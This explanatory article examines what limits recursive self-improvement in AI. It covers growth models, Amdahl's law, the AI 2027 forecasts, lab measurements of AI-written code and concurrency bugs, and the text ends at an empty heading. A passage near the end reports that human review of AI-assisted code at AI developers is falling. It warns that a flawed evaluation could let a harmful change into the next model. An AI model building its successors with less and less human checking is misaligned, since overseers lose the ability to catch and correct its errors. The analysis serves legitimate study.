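# Bottlenecks that limit recursive self-improvement in AI systems

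## The self-improvement loop and what counts as a bottleneck

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. The idea dates from the 1960s and remained a thought experiment for its first half-century. It now describes part of the routine work at the companies that build the largest models, where engineers use their latest models for coding, debugging and experiments, and use the results to build the next ones. Researchers disagree about how fast this loop can run. Some expect each generation to arrive sooner than the one before it, until people can no longer keep up. Others expect the loop to be repeatedly held up by whatever it cannot speed up.

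A bottleneck is an input or step whose scarcity or slowness limits the whole process, however much the others improve. Possible bottlenecks include chips, the weeks that a training run takes, and the hours a person needs to check a change that an AI wrote in a minute. A scarce input is not a bottleneck if another can replace it. For example, a shortage of engineers does not limit a laboratory if AI does the engineering equally well. Much of the argument about self-improvement is about which inputs can replace others.

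### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developers train a large neural network on text and other data, then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards the attempts that succeed. The next model is better partly because it gets more computing power and partly because its developers have made many changes to how it is built and trained.

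A change to the recipe starts as an idea, such as a different mixture of data or a cheaper version of one of the network's parts. A researcher writes the code for it or gives the job to an AI agent, a model that runs programs, reads the results and continues on its own. A full-sized training run is too expensive to risk on an untested idea, so the team tries the change on small models, compares them with unchanged ones, and moves to larger sizes if the gain holds. Changes that still help at those sizes go into the main run. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers also write the evaluations used to judge a model, build the infrastructure for large tests, and catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the entire loop.

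The research institute Epoch AI divides the same work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI used this scheme to sort the output of its coding agents. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

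AI development has five main inputs: human researchers, AI researchers, experimental compute, training compute and data. AI researchers are copies of a trained model set to research tasks, and they run on inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models. Experimental compute is used for trial training runs and tests, and training compute for the final run. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arrange these inputs in a chain. Human and AI researchers use experimental compute to raise algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency, training compute and data together produce capability, which in turn improves the AI researchers at the start of the chain.

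Every link in that chain was already growing before AI did much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Staff at the frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Most of the computing power goes to experiments. One estimate they cite is that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs. Inputs growing at these rates would improve AI even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

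### Good's argument and the 2008 debate

The British statistician I. J. Good published the original argument for the self-improvement loop in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

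Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably". They establish that a machine can build a better machine, but not how much better it will be or how long it will take to build. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than its maker, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Each machine improves on the one before, as Good supposed, but the total improvement over the original machine approaches a limit of about 21%.

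Economist Robin Hanson and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this gap at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it, argued that a mind able to rewrite its own source code differs from every earlier source of progress. He reasoned that human culture accumulated inventions without changing the brain that produced them, but an AI would improve its own ability to invent, so a single project might go from obscurity to dominance in weeks or less. Hanson replied that past leaps in growth, such as farming and industry, had spread through whole economies. He argued that innovation comes mostly from many small, specialised improvements that many people make and trade, so even a project with very clever software would still depend on other people's improvements.

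Neither had today's systems in mind, and the current loop partly supports both views. Models do write the software that trains their successors, but they do it inside companies with thousands of staff and enormous stocks of chips, unlike a lone program in a basement. The two men disagreed about how much an improvement in thinking can achieve while everything around the thinker stays the same, and that question remains unsettled.

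### Four claims under one name

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least four different claims: that AI contributes to AI research, that AI does all of it, that progress accelerates by itself, and that capability reaches infinity in a finite time. They regularly cite evidence for the first claim to support the last.

Even specialists use the term "self-improvement" loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds the term used for everything from a model that rereads its own draft to an agent that rewrites its own code. Nearly all the papers concern improvement against a fixed external test, with people auditing the outcome. By contrast, Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own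 successor fully autonomously.

Contributing to research is a long way from doing all of it. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for half a century, and programmers use compilers to build the next compiler, yet people still work in both fields. If an AI can perform nine tenths of the tasks in a laboratory, that doesn't show whether it can perform the rest. Cunningham and colleagues add that even if AI becomes able to do the work as well as people at the same cost, companies might go on employing people because habits or regulations change slowly.

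Full automation does not guarantee that progress accelerates, because a laboratory staffed entirely by machines can run out of easy improvements and slow down, just as a human one can. Progress can also accelerate before full automation, if a fixed number of people direct agents whose growing skill more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the problems. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. If better AI software alone drives it, on a fixed stock of chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

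Even accelerating growth need not make capability infinite at any date. If capability grows by 10% in the first year, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on, growth speeds up every year without end, but capability always remains finite. After twenty years, it is about 730,000 times its starting level. Real accelerations can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. The researchers expect "growth spurts" of this sort because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

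### The growth equation

Economists have a standard way to write the contest between growing effort and growing difficulty. It goes back to a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones, and in its application to AI it reads:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, also called software efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is research effort, which combines the work of people and AI researchers with experimental compute. The constant δ only sets the scale for converting effort into progress.

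The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, is the parallelization penalty. Multiplying simultaneous research effort by N multiplies the rate of progress by N to the power λ, so at λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in effort makes progress only ten times faster. The penalty arises partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0, they do not get harder, and constant effort yields the same percentage gain every year. At β = 1, constant effort yields the same absolute gain every year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

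To see whether progress accelerates, divide both sides by A. The left side becomes the growth rate of efficiency, g:

g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With constant effort and any β above 0, g falls as A rises, so progress slows. The loop changes this, because better software also means more research. If a company needs half as much computing power to run an AI researcher of a given ability, the same chips will run twice as many. Suppose then that effort grows in proportion to efficiency, R = cA, where c is a constant. Substituting gives:

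g = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which is to say only if r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the return to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, g can stay constant only if efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort, and that is where the ratio gets its meaning.)

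If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the length of later doublings depends on β. If β is 0.9, r is about 0.67, the second doubling takes nearly 15 months, and the tenth takes six and a half years. If β is 0.6, r is exactly 1 and every doubling takes 12 months. If β is 0.4, r is 1.5, the second doubling takes about 10.4 months, and the tenth takes just under three and a half months. Because the doubling times in this last case shrink by the same proportion each time, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. The equation therefore produces infinite efficiency at a finite date whenever r stays above 1. This result depends on λ and β staying constant, and no one has a good reason to expect that over infinitely many doublings.

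Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The assumption that R rises in proportion to A is as doubtful as the estimates. If effort grows only as the square root of efficiency, the condition becomes r > 2, and a loop with r = 1.5 would die out. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the assumption by multiplying r by how strongly capability responds to efficiency and by how strongly research effort responds to capability. The product must exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to meet this condition. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which means the loop does not yet sustain itself, though the figure has been rising. They present the calculation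 as back-of-the-envelope.

### When one input runs short

Research effort is a blend, and the letter R hides what happens when one ingredient grows and another does not. Economists describe the blend by the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. For two equally weighted inputs X₁ and X₂ the usual formula is:

output = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

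Let X₁ be the work of AI researchers and X₂ be experimental compute. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. Suppose X₁ then increases while X₂ stays fixed.

| σ | Output with 10 times the AI researchers | Output with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

Near σ = 0, the inputs must be used in nearly fixed proportions, so extra AI researchers add nothing. At σ = 2, they replace compute fairly well, and the fixed supply of compute slows growth without stopping it. The row for σ = 0.5 matters most for the bottleneck argument. The first tenfold increase in AI researchers looks useful, but further increases add almost nothing because output can never exceed 2.

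Every value of σ below 1 implies a ceiling of this kind, but its height varies from 2 at σ = 0.5 to 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. Someone who shows that an input is essential therefore shows that a limit exists, but may show very little about whether it is close enough to matter. In the growth equation, R stops rising with A once a loop comes close to the ceiling, and the growth rate falls even if r is comfortably above 1.

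### How much of the research AI does now

The best-known figures measure the amount of code. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark themselves say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their value. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also said that AI writes 80% of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*.

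Writing code is one of six phases, and Anthropic tried to cover the other five in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), staff drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal records and had Claude grade how much of each kind AI did. In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Because Claude did the grading, the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the rise is large enough to remain clear even with a fair amount of error.

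The share of computing power that goes to AI researchers is harder to establish. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it in September. OpenAI does publish usage figures. In mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the median had reached $2,400 by October, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. The median's fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

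Spending reflects how long the agents run but doesn't measure what they achieve. OpenAI reported in November that, without human intervention, agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated during that time, so some of the improvement may come from people choosing tasks better. Agents' success also varies by type of task. Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate for checks on training runs and a 75% failure rate for complex coding of inference systems.

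How much this speeds up AI progress is a separate question, and informed people differ widely on the answer. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times the output they would manage without AI. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough. The gap between these figures reflects a disagreement about bottlenecks, since a higher figure implies that more of the process is limited by something other than labour.

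In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported the results of an outside review of Anthropic, for which it spent 11 weeks examining the company's records and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. It also notes that the 1.9 estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot retrace much of the reasoning.

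This is good evidence that AI contributes to AI research, and some evidence that it now speeds up progress. It cannot show that the acceleration sustains itself. That would require the same speed-up with chips and staff held constant, and both are still growing quickly. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, ten months before Claude Code existed, and links it to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

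According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic had already run into a smaller bottleneck by June, when its engineers were merging so much machine-written code that human review had become the slow step. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the gain from those that do.

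## Steps that do not speed up

Amdahl's law shows how much a slow step such as human review can cost. It comes from the design of computers with many processors, but it applies to any job that consists of separate steps. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The sum in the outer brackets is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. Suppose a programmer spends 5% of the day looking through existing code, and a new tool makes that instant. The other 95% remains, so the programmer works 1/0.95 times as fast, a gain of about 5%. If AI instead makes 90% of a job a hundred times faster, the new duration is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the old one, and the whole job goes about 9.2 times faster. Making the same 90% two hundred times faster raises the overall speedup only to about 9.6,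 and no improvement to that part alone can raise it to 10.

### Maxwell's subtasks and Engelbart's tools

The 5% example comes from John Maxwell's essay *Why AI may not foom* (2013), which applies Amdahl's law to self-improving AI. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's intelligence.) Maxwell divides the work of changing a program into eight subtasks: choosing a feature, recalling how the relevant code works, thinking of ways to build the feature, comparing them, writing the code, testing it, finding the cause of a bug and working out a fix. A tool that helps with one subtask leaves the other seven as slow as before. Maxwell suspects that a mind may have the same structure. If intelligence depends on many different modules that share the computation fairly evenly, upgrading one module improves the whole only slightly, and a gain of several orders of magnitude requires radical improvements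 to nearly all of them.

The same arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion, because the largest gains come from eliminating the last subtasks. Suppose the eight subtasks take equally long. Eliminating four of them doubles the programmer's speed, eliminating six quadruples it, and eliminating seven multiplies it by eight. Eliminating all eight removes the limit. Someone who watches the first four subtasks disappear will therefore see only a modest improvement, even if the rest are about to follow.

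One commenter on Maxwell's essay pointed out that an AI might reach the limit set by Amdahl's law only after it had become superintelligent, which "wouldn't be very comforting". The objection is fair because the law limits the ratio of the new speed to the old one but doesn't determine how capable a system will be when it nears that limit.

Maxwell also draws on the history of computing. Between about 1970 and 2001, better compilers made typical programs 3.3 times faster if they worked mainly with whole numbers and 8.1 times faster if they worked mainly with decimals. That is roughly 4% and 7% a year, much slower than chips improved. Maxwell suggests that chips improved so quickly because shrinking a transistor doesn't require improving dozens of different components. The compiler figures support this only loosely, since he attributes the slow progress to the variety of programs a compiler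 must handle, which is a different problem from a long chain of steps.

A closer precedent is the work of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. He planned to make his team radically more productive by having it improve its own computers and software. In principle this is a self-improvement loop, and because it never led to runaway improvement, it looks like evidence against fast self-improvement. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky dismissed the plan as "insufficiently recursive". Maxwell agrees and attributes this to Amdahl's law, since better tools shortened some of the team's subtasks but the same people still had to do the rest.

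If that explanation is right, Engelbart's experience shows little about a tool that also takes over the thinking. Today's coding agents take over some of it. They write code, test it and trace bugs, which covers much of Maxwell's list, but high-level planning still makes up very little of what OpenAI's agents produce.

### The bet in AI 2027

In April 2025, forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. They estimated how long people would need to reach each of several milestones without AI assistance or more computing power, then how much AI would shorten that time. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which does any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the best human researcher's whole job with the same advantages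 in speed and cost. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human one, and the fourth is artificial superintelligence, which far exceeds the best people at every cognitive task.

The first two columns of figures below are the forecasters' median estimates. The third is calculated on the assumption that the speed-up stays constant between milestones, and the last shows how much of the work could remain at human speed, according to Amdahl's law.

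| Stage | Time without AI | Speed-up | Time with AI | Most work that can stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months | 20% |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 | 5 months | 0.4% |

In a 40-hour week, 0.4% is less than ten minutes. For superintelligence itself the forecasters assumed a speed-up of 2,000, which leaves 72 seconds.

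Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, doubted that AI could speed up nearly every part of AI research. Developing a model involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and Newman expected some of these activities to take much longer to automate than others. In his example, AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but provides little or no help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can become at most a hundred times faster.

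The forecasters had anticipated such an objection. Suppose that running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, but AI is extremely good at choosing which experiments to run. Progress could still more than double, because the laboratory would run fewer useless experiments. If it needed only a quarter as many to make the same discoveries, running them would take a quarter of the time, even though AI had not sped up any single experiment. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but choosing experiments well enough reduces that amount. Newman replied that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire long after it learns to run them.

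One reader of the essay drew an analogy with evolution. People built aircraft by avoiding methods that take a million years, not by speeding up the process that produced birds. An AI might likewise avoid months-long experiments and look for ideas that it can test on small, quickly trained models. Newman agreed that this would be valuable but doubted that better algorithms alone would be enough, since they might not improve some aspects of a model.

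Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. The forecasters define a superhuman AI researcher as one that matches the best people even at tasks that would otherwise hold up the research. Greenblatt added that AI can speed up a task without doing it any better than a person. If AI systems are as good as people at Newman's ten remaining activities but run 30 times faster, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. He thought any serious limit beyond that would have to come from computing power.

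In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But the milestones are defined broadly, so reaching them may take longer than the forecasters supposed. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be better than people at nearly everything, developers must build something close to a general superhuman intelligence without that researcher's help. Newman still doubted that AI would progress quickly on messy tasks whose results are hard to check. He also wanted a full account of the activities that go into building a model but could not find one. Anthropic's grading of 15,000 internal tasks in 2026 is a step towards such an account.

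Newman was right to concede that, by definition, no step stays at human speed once AI does every step faster. But the exchange doesn't show when that will happen. In practice, the share of work that remains at human speed changes as companies reroute, drop or automate the slow steps. If that share is 10%, the overall speed-up is limited to tenfold. The limit rises to twentyfold at 5% and fortyfold at 2.5%. A forecast based on Amdahl's law therefore needs an estimate of how quickly the share will shrink, which can't be obtained from today's bottlenecks alone.

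### When slow tasks dominate the cost

Economists make a similar argument about cost. When tasks are complements, the ones that lag behind come to dominate spending, even if nobody gets worse at them. Tasks are complements when more of one is of limited use without more of the others, which means that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1. If AI makes 90% of a job a hundred times faster, the other 10% takes up 92% of the job's new total time, and 92% of its budget if every hour costs the same.

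Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, derive the largest possible gain when one input becomes unlimited and the others stay fixed. For σ below 1, output can rise at most by this factor:

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here θ is the initial weight of the automated input, so a 1% increase in that input at first raises output by θ%. If θ is 0.9, output can grow at most 2.2-fold at σ = 0.25, tenfold at σ = 0.5 and 10,000-fold at σ = 0.8. The limit at σ = 0.5 is 1/(1 − θ), the same as in Amdahl's law.

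Amdahl's law describes a worker who must complete every step but can use the time saved on fast steps for the slow ones. The gain will be smaller than the law implies if the programmers whom AI frees from writing code can't review it, and larger if AI can do part of the reviewing. Two companies with the same slow step can therefore face very different limits, depending on who or what can help with it.

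Rising costs also give a company a reason to work on the bottleneck. When the slow tenth takes up 92% of the budget, halving its cost cuts the total by 46%. Before automation, the same improvement would have saved only 5%.

### Growth spurts

To show how a growth spurt can stall, Cunningham and colleagues describe a model whose training requires two processes. The computing costs of the two add up, so overall algorithmic efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the parts as follows:

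1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves A₂ but not A₁. Suppose that the first process initially costs 10 units of computing power and the second costs 90.

| Improvement in A₂ | Cost of first process | Cost of second process | Overall improvement | Second process's share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 90 | none | 90% |
| 10-fold | 10 | 9 | 5.3-fold | 47% |
| 100-fold | 10 | 0.9 | 9.2-fold | 8% |
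| 1,000-fold | 10 | 0.09 | 9.9-fold | 0.9% |

The first tenfold improvement in A₂ makes the whole more than five times as efficient, while the third adds only about 8%.

The share in the last column, e, also measures how strongly the loop feeds back on itself, because a 1% rise in A₂ raises A by e%. Let a be the percentage by which a 1% rise in A₂ changes the speed of its own further improvement. Let b be the percentage by which a 1% rise in A changes that speed, by making AI more capable. With A₁ fixed, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for accelerating growth in A becomes:

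a + be − (1 − e) > 1

The term −(1 − e) appears because each improvement in A₂ makes the next one matter less to overall efficiency. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 1.2. If the second process were the only one, e would always be 1, the left side would be 1.4, and the acceleration would never stop. With both processes, the left side starts at 1.18 but drops to 1 when e falls to 82%. By then A₂ has only doubled, and overall efficiency is up 1.8-fold. Efficiency can still rise more than fivefold from there, but its growth rate will fall.

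In this example, anyone who measured the loop at the start would correctly find a self-sustaining acceleration, but would be badly wrong to extrapolate it, because the acceleration ends unless AI starts to improve the first process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new architectures, where checking an idea takes more. If they are right, rapid gains in efficiency are weak evidence about progress in architecture design.

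### What happened to programmers' output

Software development is the best place to look for these effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer and colleagues note that field experiments with tools that complete lines of code found productivity gains of roughly 26%, whereas in METR's 2025 randomised trial, AI agents made experienced open-source developers 19% less productive. Both results are now outdated. Cunningham and colleagues write that technical workers in a survey METR published in May 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but people's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable. None of these results shows which step of the work held developers back.

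Demirer and colleagues trace where the gains go. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The study covers tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The combined effect of all three shrinks at each stage between writing code and publishing software:

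| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues estimate from this pattern that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. If the two have equal weight at some stage, even unlimited code from the previous stage can raise that stage's output by only 26%. This is direct evidence for a bottleneck in reviewing, combining and releasing code. But the units differ from stage to stage, and a developer can put more improvements into each release, so the fall from 17.3 to 1.3 probably overstates how much of the gain disappears. The data also cover only public projects and developers who adopted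 their tools by December 2025.

The researchers also found that the number of new applications rose in most of the four software marketplaces they examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them. This bottleneck matters less for self-improvement than for AI's effect on the economy, because a laboratory can use a better training method without waiting for the public to discover it.

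*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44. AI accounts for a 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold increase, depending on how much of the improvement that reached all developers at once was due to AI.

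Human review was a clear bottleneck at the company. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of changes with a human comment therefore rose roughly 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers. Careful human review hardly sped up, and the company tripled its output by requiring less of it. Automated review expanded from 19% of changes to 84%.

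After the company relaxed human review, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If review had been catching many serious errors, that share would probably have risen. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. By these measures, relaxing review did not expose another slow step. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. They also found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer projects, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. That difference may help explain METR's 2025 result, which came from developers on mature projects.

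AI developers may be making the same trade. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI involvement received a formal review from another person. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%. Public repositories may not reflect how these organisations treat their most important internal code.

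Skipping a review lets development go faster immediately, but the harm from the errors it would have caught may take much longer to appear. In ordinary software, users eventually run into the bug. In AI research, a mistake in an evaluation can make a harmful change look like an improvement, and developers may then build that change into the next model.

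## Why concurrent software is hard to write, and what that limits

Concurrent software is especially prone to mistakes that survive both careful review and thorough testing. In a concurrent program, several activities are in progress at once and must coordinate. Parallel software runs them simultaneously. AI depends heavily on both, because computers now become more powerful mostly by doing more things at once. If such programs are too hard to write, a company or an AI that acquires ten times as many chips may get much less than ten times the benefit.

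### Processors stopped getting faster

Until the early 2000s, most programmers could ignore concurrency. Their programs ran faster on each year's new computers without any changes, because manufacturers kept raising the clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second. Clock speeds levelled off around the beginning of 2003 because faster chips ran too hot, used too much power and leaked too much current, as the programmer Herb Sutter explained in *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2004). Intel's processors had reached 2 gigahertz (two billion steps a second) in August 2001, and at the earlier rate of growth they would have reached 10 gigahertz by early 2005. Intel gave up its plans for a 4-gigahertz chip in autumn 2004.

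Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on each chip, so they used them to put several processors, called cores, side by side. But a program written as one sequence of instructions can use only one core, so on a chip with 100 cores it leaves at least 99% of the processing power idle. Splitting the program across cores doesn't recover all of that power, because the cores spend time keeping their copies of the data consistent and waiting for each other. Two 3-gigahertz cores therefore do less work than one 6-gigahertz core would. According to an article in ACM Queue, mainstream developers had been able to ignore concurrency for 30 years, but parallel machines would now force them to change how they worked.

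### Races and deadlocks

A thread is a sequence of instructions that shares memory with other sequences in the same program. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 10. Each thread reads the counter, adds 1 and writes the result back. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 12. But if both read 10 before either writes, both write 11, and one addition is lost. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the threads' steps run. The two threads' six steps can interleave in 20 ways, and only two of them give 12.

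The usual remedy is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. A thread takes the lock before it reads the counter and releases it after writing, so no other thread can interfere. But locks can cause deadlock. If one thread holds lock A and waits for lock B, while another holds B and waits for A, neither will ever continue. Threads that always take locks in the same order can't deadlock in this way. *The Problem with Threads* (Lee, 2006) argues that this rule is hard to follow in practice because the description of a routine doesn't list the locks it takes. To find them, a programmer has to read the routine and every routine it calls.

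Testing misses many of these faults because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. The orders also aren't equally likely, and the harmful ones may be very rare. If a fault appears once in a million runs, a thousand test runs have about a 0.1% chance of catching it, but a thousand customers who each run the program a thousand times a day will hit it about once a day. Sutter had met many teams whose programs worked perfectly at customer sites until one customer bought a machine with several real processors and data became corrupted at unpredictable moments.

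Lee shows how hard it can be to get even a simple program right. The program stores a value and notifies a list of other components, called listeners, whenever the value changes. With one thread, this takes a few lines. With several, one thread may add a listener while another is working through the list, which will probably crash the program. A lock around the whole operation prevents that but makes deadlock possible, because a listener may need a second lock held by a thread that is waiting to add a listener. The programmer can avoid this by copying the list while holding the lock and notifying the listeners after releasing it. But if two threads change the value in quick succession, the notifications may now arrive in the wrong order and leave the listeners with an outdated value.

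Lee's own group at Berkeley took unusual care in writing the core of Ptolemy II, a system for modelling concurrent programs, in 2000. Concurrency experts reviewed the code, and automated tests, run every night on a two-processor machine, covered 100% of it. People used the software widely for four years before it deadlocked on 26 April 2004. Full coverage meant that the tests ran every line at least once, but not necessarily in every possible order.

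Lee also describes a theoretical problem with threads. In sequential software, two routines are interchangeable if they always produce the same result from the same starting state, so a programmer can swap in a faster one and check only that routine. In threaded software, another thread may change the shared memory while a routine is running, so two routines that agree when they run alone may give different results. To check a replacement, the programmer has to consider every other thread that might run alongside it. This matters for self-improvement because a program that improves its own code would spend much of its time making such replacements.

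Lee therefore predicted that concurrency bugs would surface as multi-core chips spread, and that heavier use of threads would make computers "nearly unusable". That did not happen, even though practically every phone now has several cores. Most phone software works, partly because most programmers leave concurrency to specialists, an approach Lee thought helpful but insufficient. Databases manage conflicting changes for the programs that use them. Web servers handle mostly unrelated requests. With MapReduce, Google's system for processing huge data sets, a programmer supplies ordinary pieces of code and the system spreads the work over many machines. Sutter was more optimistic than Lee from the start. He thought concurrent programming, once learned, was not much harder than the object-oriented style most programmers had already mastered.

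### Fixed and growing workloads

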